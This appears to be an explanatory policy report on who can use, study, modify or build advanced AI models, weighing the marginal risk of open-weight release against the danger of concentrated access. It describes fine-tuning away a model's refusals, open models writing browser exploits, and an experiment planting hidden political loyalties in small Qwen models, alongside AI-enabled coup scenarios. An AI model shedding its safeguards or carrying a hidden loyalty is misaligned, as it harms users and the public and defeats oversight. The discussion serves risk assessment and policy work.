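# Public access to advanced AI and the safety of frontier development

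## What access to advanced AI means and who has it now

Access to advanced AI means being able to use, study, modify or build the most capable AI systems. A few companies, mostly in the United States and China, develop nearly all of these systems. They sell some to anyone who can pay, reserve others for organisations they have vetted, and keep others for their own staff. One of the main disputes in AI policy is now whether wider or narrower access makes the public safer.

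Advanced AI systems are models, which are programs that learn from huge collections of text, images and code to answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks. What a model learns is stored in its weights, the billions or trillions of numbers that training adjusts step by step to improve the output. Weights matter for policy because they fit in a file, and anyone who has the file can run and alter the model. Training and running a model both take compute, or computing power, which in practice requires large numbers of specialised chips called GPUs. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given date, whether or not its developer has released it.

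### Using, studying, modifying and building

A hospital, a university laboratory and a criminal group might all want the same model. The hospital would use it to summarise patient records and help its researchers with biology. The laboratory would study why the model sometimes states falsehoods with confidence. The criminal group would use it to write code for breaking into hospital computers.

Using a model means sending it questions or tasks and getting output back. The hospital needs little more than this, and it may be enough for the criminals too if the model will do what they ask. Developers try to prevent such misuse with safeguards: refusals, filters, monitoring and account checks.

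Researchers can learn a good deal about how a model behaves by sending it thousands of test questions. Interpretability research, which traces the internal computations behind an answer, often requires access to the model's weights, as Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) note in *Beyond Release*.

Modifying a model means changing its weights, usually by fine-tuning, which is a short extra round of training on chosen examples. The hospital might fine-tune the model on its own clinical notes, while the criminals would fine-tune it to remove its refusals.

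Building means training a new model, and for a frontier model that takes compute, data and expert staff on a scale that none of the three can afford. The line between building and modifying a model is not sharp, though. According to its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, the Chinese developer Moonshot AI made its newest model by giving an older one, Kimi K3, a much larger amount of further training. The score on the company's own test of long coding tasks rose from about 56% to 61%. K3's weights were already public, so another group with enough compute and skill could have tried the same.

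### Closed, open-weight, open-source and internal models

A closed model is one whose developer keeps the weights private. Outsiders can use it only through the developer's service, if there is one, in a chat window or through an API (a connection through which other software sends requests). A hospital can open an account, and a laboratory can send the model questions but cannot look inside it. Criminals can open accounts too, but the developer can monitor and limit their requests or close their accounts. Some developers also let customers fine-tune closed models through the API, and Solaiman and colleagues warn that this can override safeguards in closed models too, even when the customer means no harm.

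An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. A hospital can run such a model on its own machines, so patient records never leave the building, and a laboratory can study the model's internal workings. Criminals can also modify it so that it no longer refuses harmful requests. The developer cannot see them do this or recall their copy.

An open-source model goes further, since its developer also releases the code and enough about the training data for others to study and rebuild it. People often call any downloadable model "open source", but few meet this definition. In August 2026 Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, checked sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the account of training data that the standard definition of open source requires (*The State of Open Source AI*, 2026). Kimi K3 is typical. NVIDIA's description of the model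 (2026) lists the size, collection and labelling of the training data as undisclosed. The laboratory can therefore examine K3 but cannot check whether a given falsehood came from the data. One exception is the national model that a Swiss public consortium trained on public supercomputers and released with its weights, data and training code.

An internal model is one that only the developer's staff, and perhaps a few partners, can use. None of the three parties can use it, and they may not know it exists.

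These labels describe a release decision and can change quickly. When Willison (2026) tried the model in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* on 23 October, he could reach it only through Moonshot's service. Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, so the leading open-weight model was in effect closed for twelve days.

### Why a downloadable model can be out of reach

Irene Solaiman, head of global policy at Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models, argues that "open versus closed" is too coarse a distinction. She separates availability, which means a developer has released some part of a system, from accessibility, which means a given person can use that part. Whether an available part is also accessible depends on three variables.

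**Resources** are the hardware and money needed to run a model. Solaiman and colleagues calculated the cost of running Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model from Meta that was among the best available in early 2025. It needed at least eight H100 chips, at about $25,000 each, with the weights stored in a compressed form, and twelve at full precision with the longest inputs. The chips would therefore cost $200,000 to $300,000, not counting servers, electricity and staff.

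The hardware cost has since grown. K3.1 Pro is based on Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights, according to Hugging Face's *Kimi K3*. Stored at four bits each, the weights take up about 1.4 terabytes. Just holding them in memory would require eighteen H100s, which would cost about $450,000 at the same price. NVIDIA tested K3 on eight newer chips with more memory. For serving many users at once, Moonshot recommends clusters of 64 or more chips, according to Northflank, a company that sells help with such installations. A university laboratory may be able to download K3.1 Pro on the day of release but lack the hardware to run it.

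The hospital can rent access to the model instead. At launch, Moonshot's own service charged $2 per million tokens of input and $10 per million of output (a token is a word or a piece of one). The hospital could easily afford that, but patient records would then pass through someone else's computers, which it wanted the weights to avoid. Some small models can run on a personal computer. Solaiman and colleagues mention one, a version of DeepSeek's reasoning model with eight billion weights.

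**Technical usability** is whether a person has the skill and tools to operate the model. In a 2025 talk, *Access Considerations for Generative AI Systems Beyond Release*, Solaiman asked an audience interested in AI safety how many of them had used a language model through a text box, and how many had run one themselves in Python. Far fewer had run one in Python. Chat windows are much of the reason closed models have reached millions of people with no technical training. They also make models easier to use for people who intend harm. Solaiman's example is the man who blew up a Tesla Cybertruck on 1 January 2025, after working through his plans with ChatGPT. She argues that he used it more because it was easy to use than because of anything special about the model.

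Even professional developers can struggle to put open models to use. In a 2026 survey by Mozilla and the research firm SlashData, 79% of developers used open models and 71% used closed ones, but projects with open models reached production 12 percentage points less often. When asked about obstacles, 27% named the cost of infrastructure, 23% named the complexity of deployment, and 17% said the models were not good enough. Mozilla campaigns for open AI and has an interest in blaming the tools rather than the models, but the answers fit what Solaiman describes.

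**Utility** is whether the model does something worthwhile for a particular user. Language is the clearest example. For a hospital with Swahili-speaking patients, it matters that the language lists compiled by Solaiman and colleagues include Swahili for DeepSeek v3 and GPT-4 but not for Llama 3.1 or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each pair has one open-weight and one closed model, so openness didn't determine whether Swahili was listed.

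All three variables also affect criminals' access. High costs and awkward software keep some criminals out, along with many honest users. These barriers do little to stop a group with money, which can rent chips by the hour, and they weaken as other people build easier tools around an open-weight model.

### Who has what in December 2026

| Group | Use | Study | Modify | Build |
|---|---|---|---|---|
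| General public | Free or limited versions of closed models; small open-weight models at home | By asking questions | Small open-weight models | No |
| Paying customers | Leading closed models, with safeguards | By asking questions at scale | Open-weight models, given the hardware; some closed ones through an API | Rarely |
| Vetted partners | Leading closed models with fewer safeguards | Mainly in their own field, such as security | As for paying customers | Rarely |
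| Governments | Restricted models, through partnerships | Varies by agreement | Open-weight models | A few national models |
| Universities | As for paying customers | Weights of open models; the outside of closed ones | What their hardware allows | Mostly well below the frontier |
| Developers' staff | Internal models as well as released ones | Their own models in full | Their own models | Yes |

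Claude Fable 5.2, made by the American company Anthropic, was the strongest publicly available model on 3 December 2026, according to the index used in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). The strongest open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind, and the strongest American open-weight model was Amazon's Ergo. The other leading closed models are OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 family.

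People mainly need to pay to use any of the closed models. Anthropic sells Fable 5.2 to subscribers and to developers, at $8 per million tokens of input and $40 per million of output. OpenAI charges the same for GPT-6.2 Astra, and its launch on 17 November covered the Plus, Pro, Enterprise and Edu plans, as Rojas (2026) reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*. Google released Gemini 4 Neon a day later and did not include it in the free tier of its API, according to TrustList's *Gemini 4 Neon*, an entry in a software directory.

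Access can depend on vetting as well as money, and Anthropic's arrangement is the clearest example. The company sells one underlying model under two names (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Fable is available to everyone. When its safeguards flag a question about biology or cybersecurity, they usually pass it to an older, less capable model (Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5.2*). Mythos answers more of those questions itself and is available only to vetted security teams and life scientists.

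The hospital's clerks will hardly notice the safeguards on Fable, but its biologists may keep running into them and have to apply for Mythos through a verification programme. By default, Anthropic retains data from both versions for 30 days for safety monitoring, which the hospital's lawyers will want to discuss.

OpenAI similarly gives unrestricted access to its cyber-capable models only to vetted security researchers, government partners and corporate partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). It also sells GPT-6.2 Astra to the public with tighter safeguards, although it rates the model as meeting its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity.

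Governments can be both vetted partners and authorities that restrict access. Anthropic first deployed Mythos 5 in collaboration with the US government, through Project Glasswing, a programme for defending important software. US export controls then cut off access for a time in June 2026. Anthropic has since restored Mythos 5, and its *Claude Mythos 5.2* also reports that Glasswing has expanded to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries.

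Universities can buy the same AI products as other customers. To study advanced models, they depend on open-weight models and whatever closed developers choose to show them. They lack the compute to build such models themselves. Companies hold most of that compute and train most of the notable models.

Developers' staff have the widest access, which is also the kind outsiders know least about. OpenAI employees worked with GPT-6.1 Astra, but the company scrapped the model's planned October release after internal tests found that it fell short of the company's safety standards. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published in late November, drew on more than two dozen sources to describe similar safety concerns about stronger models at both companies. The model access gap is the difference between what a developer's staff can use and what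 outsiders can use. Outsiders cannot measure this gap well. Raschka's rankings, for instance, cover only public models, and he notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

### What the two sides disagree about

People who want narrower access argue that a model able to find software flaws or help design proteins can also help someone attack a power grid or make a pathogen, and that wider access increases the number of people who might try. People who want wider access answer that narrow access gives a few companies and governments an advantage over everyone else and leaves too few people able to notice when a model is faulty or its owner is careless.

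Both arguments are serious, and they mostly concern different kinds of access. The argument about misuse is strongest when people can modify a model or use it without monitoring. It is weaker for ordinary use of a closed model, where the developer can refuse requests and close accounts, if its safeguards work. It is a weak reason to stop a laboratory from studying a model under supervision. Letting more groups build frontier models would create a different danger, because each additional developer might get safety wrong.

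The fear of concentrated power is mainly about who can build advanced AI and who can use developers' internal models. A hospital that subscribes to Fable 5.2 still depends on Anthropic, which sets the price and the rules and decides when to withdraw a version. The complaint about undetected faults is about who can study the models. Millions of users will come across some faults in a public model, but they cannot inspect its weights or see how the developer tested it, and they cannot find faults in internal models because they have no access to them.

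A person can consistently favour wide use, deep study by outsiders and tight limits on modification. Closed models allow that combination in principle, if their developers let researchers examine them closely. Open-weight release does not, because the weights that researchers use to study a model's internals also let criminals retrain it. Much of the argument over open weights is about whether the benefits of allowing use, study and modification together justify the risks for a particular model at a particular time.

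## How to estimate the danger that wider access adds

Criminals broke into hospital computers long before language models existed, and they would continue even if no developer released another one. A release decision therefore depends on marginal risk, the danger a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools and models. Marginal risk can be negative because defenders use new models too.

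*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) turned this idea into a procedure for open-weight models. Showing that a model gives accurate information about pandemic pathogens, for example, tells us little about added danger if a web search turns up the same information. The paper checked seven earlier studies of misuse, on harms from phishing to biological weapons, and found that six had skipped at least one necessary step or covered it only in part.

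### The method, step by step

Suppose a criminal gang wants to lock a hospital's computers and demand a ransom. An estimate of what a new model adds to that danger goes like this:

1. Name the harm and the actor. "Cyberattack" is too broad, since finding a flaw in software and writing malware are different tasks. A small gang and a state's hackers also start from different places.
2. Establish what the actor can already do, and which defences already work. The gang has free hacking tools, older open-weight models and closed models that it may be able to trick.
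3. Measure the uplift, meaning how much better people do with the model than without it.
4. Subtract what defenders gain. The hospital's software suppliers can use the same model to find and fix flaws first.
5. State the uncertainty and the assumptions, such as how fast hospitals will install the fixes.

Kapoor and colleagues list six steps because they count existing defences separately. They worked through two harms, and judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers had used automated search tools for years and defenders could use AI as well. They judged the marginal risk to be considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because many open image models ran on a phone or laptop, people could tune them to depict a particular person, and several incidents had already done clear harm.

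According to the summary in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026), the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) concluded in 2024 that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights. It also concluded that the government should build the capacity to monitor models and to act as they improved.

In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that malicious users had automated the search for software flaws with open models. But in October 2026 researchers at Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, gave an open-weight model called GLM 5.3 some security fixes that the makers of the Firefox browser had published but not yet shipped to users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases of the browser, at about $1,000 each, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. This research result shows what the model can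 do and isn't evidence that criminals have used it this way. Still, anyone who repeated the 2024 analysis today would have to fill in the third step differently.

### The estimate as a formula

The steps fit into one line of arithmetic:

**added harm = (N × Δp × H) − D**

N is the number of people or groups who would try to cause the harm in a year. Δp is how much the release changes each one's chance of success. H is the harm from one success, and D is the harm that defenders prevent by using the same model.

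The figures in this example are invented. Suppose 1,000 gangs try to break into hospital systems each year, and a release raises each gang's chance of success from 2% to 3%, which leads to ten more successful attacks. At $5 million each, they cost $50 million. Suppose also that hospitals and their suppliers use the model to prevent sixteen attacks, which saves $80 million. The release then reduces expected harm by $30 million a year, and on these figures it should go ahead.

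Suppose the release also creates a small chance of an attack that shuts down hospitals across a country and does $100 billion of damage.

| Added yearly chance of the disaster | Extra ordinary attacks | Harm prevented | Expected cost of the disaster | Net added harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $50m | $80m | $0 | −$30m |
| 1 in 10,000 | $50m | $80m | $10m | −$20m |
| 1 in 1,000 | $50m | $80m | $100m | +$70m |

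The answer changes sign at a probability of 3 in 10,000. Nobody can measure whether an event that has never happened has a probability of 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000, so two careful people can agree on everything in the table except its first column and still reach opposite decisions. Much of the dispute over open weights is disagreement about a probability that nobody can measure.

The formula also treats N as fixed, but an easier crime may attract more people. If the release raised the number of gangs from 1,000 to 1,500 and their chance of success to 3%, successful attacks would rise from 20 to 45. The extra harm would be $125 million instead of $50 million, and the release would do more harm than good even without a disaster.

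Kapoor and colleagues point out that their method has no way to weigh risk against the benefits of a release, such as research and competition, or to account for the downsides of withholding a model. The method also covers only harms that somebody has thought of.

### What experiments in biology have found

Uplift is the part of the formula that experiments can measure, and some of the most careful experiments are in biology. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to a researcher who helped run the largest trial and wrote about it for METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI models. Researchers ran the experiments because written tests like this don't show whether a beginner could use the answers to get results at a laboratory bench, where the main barrier is often skill rather than knowledge. *Measuring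 skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot study with staff of Los Alamos National Laboratory, started from the same question.

For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to have the internet plus the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to have the internet alone. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that model the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. They received goals but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included useless ones. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI. The models ran without the safety filters that would normally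 screen such questions.

The main measure was whether people completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), against five of the 76 without (6.6%), so AI made no significant difference. People with AI did better at growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded against 55.3%, though that gap could also have been chance. They also got further through the procedures, with more of them completing 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents for the assembly task, and both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model.

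Because so few participants in either group succeeded, the trial was too small to reliably detect a doubling of the odds of success. It had only about a 36% chance of doing so. Its designers had expected success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, a companion survey by Parry, Williams and colleagues, asked 30 people with strong forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the outcome. Hong and colleagues report that its forecasts were 12% and 27%.

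Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks after the fact and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If the expected harm without AI were 100 units, and if AI raised the chance of a successful attack by the same factor, the release would add about 40 units, with an interval from 26 units less harm to 162 units more. The trial is therefore good evidence against a tenfold effect for beginners using mid-2025 models, but weak evidence on whether there was a modest one.

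The study also did not require participants to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the tasks into a single project, all of which would make a real attempt harder. But trained people can spot a model's mistakes and may gain more from it than beginners do, and models have improved since the study. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case.

A second study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), found something very different. It gave beginners problems to solve at a computer, with up to thirteen hours for the hardest. People with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as people with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), and they beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The groups were small, with ten people from non-scientific backgrounds and 47 with scientific training and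 programming experience, and a few participants found some of the test questions online, but the effect is large. Almost 90% of participants said that the models' safeguards caused them little difficulty in getting the information they needed.

The two results are compatible. Making a biological weapon requires both planning, which can be done on a computer, and laboratory work with living cells. A model that greatly improves the planning will not raise the chance of success by much if most people still fail in the laboratory work. This protection could weaken if robots or paid laboratories do that work instead. It could also weaken as people learn to use models better. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, the models working alone often did better than the beginners who were using them.

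### How developers have judged their own models

Developers cannot wait for an eight-week trial before each release, so they set thresholds in advance and decide whether a new model has crossed them. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology is based on marginal risk. A model crosses it if it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat, beyond what that person could do otherwise.

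Anthropic ran trials in which people with little expertise planned how to acquire a biological weapon. According to Zhang and colleagues, the uplift in those trials contributed to Anthropic's decision in 2025 to put stricter protections on Claude Opus 4. Anthropic made that decision before anyone had tested whether the model helped with the practical part. In the later laboratory trial, beginners using the same model did not finish more often than the control group.

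Anthropic kept to that approach in 2026. It treats Claude Opus 5.5, in the model's September system card, as having reached the lower of its two thresholds, which concerns known types of chemical and biological weapons. In November it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher threshold, which concerns novel weapons. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that such tests would reveal a step change in advance.

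A company's decision to treat a model as over the threshold is weaker evidence than a trial, because it means the company cannot rule out the danger and will add safeguards. Such decisions still matter for open weights, because an open-weight model of equal ability would reach the public without any filters and account checks the developer thinks the closed model needs.

### What independent tests have found in cybersecurity

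Cyber ability is easier to test because the whole attack happens on computers. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested two leading open-weight models on 70 short tasks and in simulated company networks. Taking over one of these networks requires 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. The better model, GLM-5.2, performed about as well as closed models four to seven months older, according to the institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026).

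A gang with money could have paid for access to the older closed models, so some of this ability was not new. The open models differed from them in price and supervision. A long run in the simulated network cost roughly $85 with the closed Claude Opus models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although V4-Pro did not get as far. At the lowest price, an attacker can make dozens of attempts for the cost of one with the Opus models. Safeguards hardly interfered with the tests. The non-profit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks it set, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

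The simulated networks had no defenders on duty and no penalty for setting off an alarm, so the scores overstate what would happen in a well-run hospital, though they may be more accurate for a badly run one. The institute also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, which tends to understate their abilities. Aspen Digital reports that a later joint test by the UK and US governments placed Kimi K3, a larger open-weight model, above GLM-5.2 but well below the newest closed models.

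None of these tests measured D, the harm that defenders prevent, which could be large. Programs that find flaws work equally well for people who want to fix them, and some defenders get the strongest closed models early through schemes such as Project Glasswing. The Firefox experiment suggests that who benefits depends on how quickly users install fixes. A published fix shows attackers where the flaw was, and they can now use a cheap model to turn it into an attack before most users have the update. An open-weight release could therefore reduce harm to organisations that install updates within hours but increase it for those that take months.

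### Why a released model cannot be taken back

A developer that misjudges the danger of a closed model can tighten its filters, block accounts or switch the model off. It can do none of this to copies of an open-weight model that other people hold. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the science by an international group of experts, removing the file from hosting sites stops many casual users, but determined people can still find a copy saved or posted elsewhere. The developer can also release a corrected version, but it can't make anyone install it.

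Anyone running a private copy of a model can also remove its safeguards. Filters, monitoring and account checks are separate from the weights, so they can be left out. Refusals do come with the weights, because the developer trains the model to decline certain requests. But that training mostly affects whether the model will answer and leaves much of its knowledge in place, so further training can undo it. Toh and Jain cite work in which researchers removed the refusals of a 70-billion-weight model for under $200 of computing. The largest models cost more to alter and run, but only one capable group has to alter a model, since it can then post the altered version for everyone else.

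The most promising defence is to keep dangerous material out of the training data, since nobody can recover knowledge that a model never learned. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites research in which this filtering resisted harmful retraining ten times better than safeguards developers add afterwards. But filtering may remove useful knowledge too, and a user can still give the model the missing documents. Partial filtering may achieve little. OpenAI roughly halved some of the biology data used to train its gpt-oss model and saw no clear drop in biology scores.

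When a release can't be reversed, the formula also has to include how long the harm would last. The illustrative release did $70 million of net harm a year. If the model were closed and the developer withdrew it after three months, the net harm would total $17.5 million. If the weights were open, the harm would continue for as long as the model gave attackers something they could not get elsewhere.

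That last condition gives open developers a fair argument. If a rival will release an equally capable model in six months, an earlier release adds only six months of danger. But every developer can make the same argument about the next one. Ten releases that each raise attackers' chance of success by 7% will nearly double it, even though each looks minor compared with the one before. A developer therefore has to consider the total danger as well as the increase.

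### Testing the most dangerous version

Because others can alter an open-weight model, testing only the version that the developer releases can be badly misleading. To account for this, OpenAI made its own dangerous versions of gpt-oss before releasing the model in August 2025, as *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* describes (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025). It assumed an attacker with expert staff and computing power worth millions of dollars, who could retrain an existing model but not build one. The team trained the model to refuse almost no harmful requests, and then to perform as well as possible in biology or cybersecurity.

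The retraining improved the model's biology results considerably, partly because the model no longer refused. The retrained gpt-oss still scored below the closed o3 model on all but one of OpenAI's own tests, and o3 was below the "High" threshold. On tests by the non-profit SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 and three to five points above DeepSeek's R1, an earlier open-weight model. It remained worse than human experts at debugging laboratory procedures. The retraining made little difference in cybersecurity, where no version took over the simulated networks without hints.

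Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss would add a small amount of biological ability to what open models already offered. The design was sound and tested the right object. But OpenAI was judging its own product, and it did not retrain the rival models it used for comparison. The lack of retraining probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to those rivals than it was. Attackers with better data or supporting software might have got more out of gpt-oss. The conclusion is also specific to mid-2025, because the comparison was with other models from that time.

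Few developers could match this testing effort, and it covers only one model at a time. Once a model's weights are public, other people make many variants of it, and a good result for the original does not apply to those variants. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists testing so many variants as an unsolved problem, partly because each retraining test uses so much computing power.

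### A procedure for open-weight releases

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), published in November, combines marginal-risk and worst-case analysis into a procedure for developers. Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, developed the framework with Z.AI, the Chinese company that makes the GLM models. Z.AI therefore has a commercial interest in the rules for open release.

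In the first of the procedure's six stages, a developer identifies how open release changes the risks of misuse and accident. The framework leaves out the risk of humans losing control of AI because Tse and colleagues see no substantial evidence that open release increases that risk.

The next step is to set a danger threshold. Whether a model crosses it depends on four things: where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it can do after hostile retraining, and how well society can absorb the harm. A model crosses the threshold when the combined danger from the first three exceeds what society can absorb. Open release increases the danger from the first two, so an open-weight model should reach the threshold at a lower level of ability than a closed one.

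In the analysis stage, the developer tests deliberately altered versions of the model, as OpenAI did, and compares the results with those from existing tools and models. A model that surpasses the best closed models needs the most intensive testing and an outside audit, while one well below them needs only a simplified check. The developer should test again whenever the training data, the tools the model can use or the way the model is released changes materially.

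The evaluation stage sorts the model into one of three zones.

| Zone | Finding | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Risk is broadly acceptable, even for altered versions | Release the weights, with documentation and monitoring of feedback |
| Yellow | Risk is tolerable only with further measures by the developer and hosting sites | Restrict the release or widen it in stages |
| Red | The model crosses a line such as serious help with biological or cyber attacks | Suspend or postpone release |

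Mitigation, the fifth stage, has to happen mostly before release, for example by filtering training data. Governance covers the developer's internal reviews and the companies that host or adapt the model. Tse and colleagues do not settle who should be responsible for harm caused by an altered copy.

The framework lists the right questions in a sensible order but gives less help with answering them. It recommends a "holistic judgment", which the developer makes about its own product, and gives no figures for how much uplift, or how many likely attackers, should move a model from green to yellow. The resilience test is also hard to apply to a model file that reaches every country at once, because a release that well-defended hospitals could withstand will also reach the gangs that attack poorly defended ones. If a developer discovers that a released model belongs in the red zone, the only measures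 left in the framework are those the rest of society can take.

Z.AI's own GLM-5.3 is the framework's example of good practice. The company let vetted security partners test the model first, then widened access, and published the weights after finishing its safety evaluations. Z.AI announced that plan in August 2026, and two months later Epoch AI used the model to write the Firefox attacks. Z.AI may still have decided correctly, because other models might have done the same and defenders may have gained more than attackers. But a careful process can end with a cheap and capable attack tool in public hands, and outsiders could better judge the decision if the framework required developers to publish their estimate of the harm on each side.

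### Should open models be permitted by default?

Because the estimate is so uncertain, governments need a rule for acting on unclear evidence. *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, argues that governments should permit open models by default and restrict one only if strong evidence shows an unacceptable risk that less burdensome measures can't reduce.

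Several arguments support judging wider access by the danger it adds. Societies do not usually restrict a technology with many uses because someone can imagine a disaster, and a rule that did so could block almost anything. A model's safeguards are also only one barrier among many. Banks can block payments, software companies can fix flaws, and firms that sell synthetic DNA can screen their customers. Precautionary rules also burden open developers more than closed ones, because only closed developers can meet a demand for monitoring. The losses from a restriction are hard to see, because nobody can count the tools that people would have built. By August 2025, developers had shared more than 160,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models alone.

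The commentary accepts that a dangerous open model may be impossible to withdraw. If necessary, it would require outside testing before release and a documented decision. So the disagreement is more about how to respond to unclear test results than about whether to test.

Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) argue instead, in *Beyond the Binary*, that access should widen in tiers, and only as developers demonstrate safety. They don't count the absence of a catastrophe so far as evidence of safety, because people may learn that a model has crossed a dangerous threshold only after it has been released and misused. Tests of past models would not have warned of a sudden jump in ability in a later one.

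Evidence is mixed on whether AI ability jumps suddenly. In April 2026, two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest increases in cyber ability that the UK institute had seen since it began testing. The institute cautions that its results for open models do not predict whether those models will make the same leap. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, denies that there was a sudden jump and says the newest models are in line with long-term trends. It cites a software engineering test on which researchers forecast in early 2025 that scores would rise from about 60% to 87% within a year. The forecast was roughly right.

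Steady progress on single steps can produce a sudden change in whole attacks. If an attack has 32 steps that must all succeed on the first try, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes the attack about 3% of the time. At 97% per step it succeeds about 38% of the time, and at 99% about 72%. A test that scores single steps would show slow improvement even as the model went from nearly useless to dangerous at completing attacks. Real attackers can retry some steps, which reduces this effect but does not remove it.

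Confident evidence of harm is hard to get even when the harm is real, which counts against the simple form of permission by default. The best laboratory trial so far would usually have missed a doubling of the odds. A rule that treats "no significant effect" as a pass will let through some models it should have stopped, and the mistake is irreversible if their weights are open.

Without a limit, the precautionary reply would justify holding back every model, since no test can prove that a jump in ability will not happen. It also leaves out a source of warning. Open-weight models have so far trailed the best closed ones by some months, so jumps have tended to appear first in models that their developers can still restrict. A government or an open developer can look at what the closed models of six months ago could do and what safeguards their makers thought necessary.

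A reasonable default therefore depends on how a model compares with those already in use. If it is no more capable than older open models, even after hostile retraining, those who want to restrict it should have to justify doing so. If it matches closed models whose developers keep strict safeguards on biology or cybersecurity, its developer should have to show why those safeguards are unnecessary. The case for permitting an open-weight model by default would be weakest if it overtook the best closed models, because there would be no comparable earlier model to learn from.

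## How to estimate the danger of keeping access narrow

In August 2026 Anthropic described an internal model called Model 2. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that staff used the model heavily for coding, long tasks and generating data, and that the company had no plans to release it. Criminals could not use Model 2 against a hospital, but Anthropic still used it internally, and outsiders knew little about it beyond what the company chose to report.

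The danger of keeping access narrow is the portion of the harm from restricted access that wider access would have prevented. Critics of restriction worry about several harms, and opening a model to the public would help with only some of them.

### Control by a few companies or officials

In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the data company Databricks, compares AI with railways, oil and electricity. He argues that whoever controls something every business needs can decide who competes and on what terms. Newcomers can't easily build their own frontier models, because training one costs billions of dollars. He accepts that AI could help people mount cyberattacks or make biological weapons, but he objects to a handful of companies deciding alone how to handle these risks. He would rather build a research commons that many institutions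 share.

His main example is Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026. Anthropic normally told users when the model's safeguards passed their request to an older model, but not when the safeguards flagged suspected distillation, which means training another model on Fable's answers. Researchers protested, and Anthropic apologised and made the switch visible two days later, according to the Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026). A company can therefore quietly worsen a tool that other people's research depends on. But public criticism worked quickly here, partly because Fable was a public product that researchers could discuss.

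A much worse possibility is that a small group uses AI to seize a government. As Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in 2025, a traditional coup needs many soldiers and officials to cooperate, and any of them can refuse. If AI systems do the work of those soldiers and officials, the plotters need far fewer willing people. In one scenario in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), an AI company's executive and a few trusted researchers get unrestricted access to the company's next model and gradually use it to gather power.

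According to Lamerton's summary on the forum LessWrong, Davidson and his co-authors name three risk factors. An institution's leaders could make its AI workforce loyal to them alone, someone could hide a loyalty inside a model, or a small group could have exclusive access to abilities useful in a coup. Only exclusive access follows directly from narrow release.

Power could also concentrate legally. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes how a leading company might make a temporary advantage permanent, for example by filing patents on an unprecedented scale or shaping regulation in its favour.

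The evidence for the coup argument is mostly reasoning about future systems. Davidson puts the chance of an AI-enabled coup at about 10% over the next 30 years, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*. That figure is an expert's judgment and isn't based on past cases. Lamerton's post does report an experiment on hidden loyalties, in which the team trained small versions of Alibaba's Qwen models to favour a particular politician and, in narrow circumstances, to encourage users to take extreme and harmful actions on that politician's behalf. The experiment shows that someone could plant such a loyalty, at least in a small model, but it isn't evidence that anyone has done so in a product.

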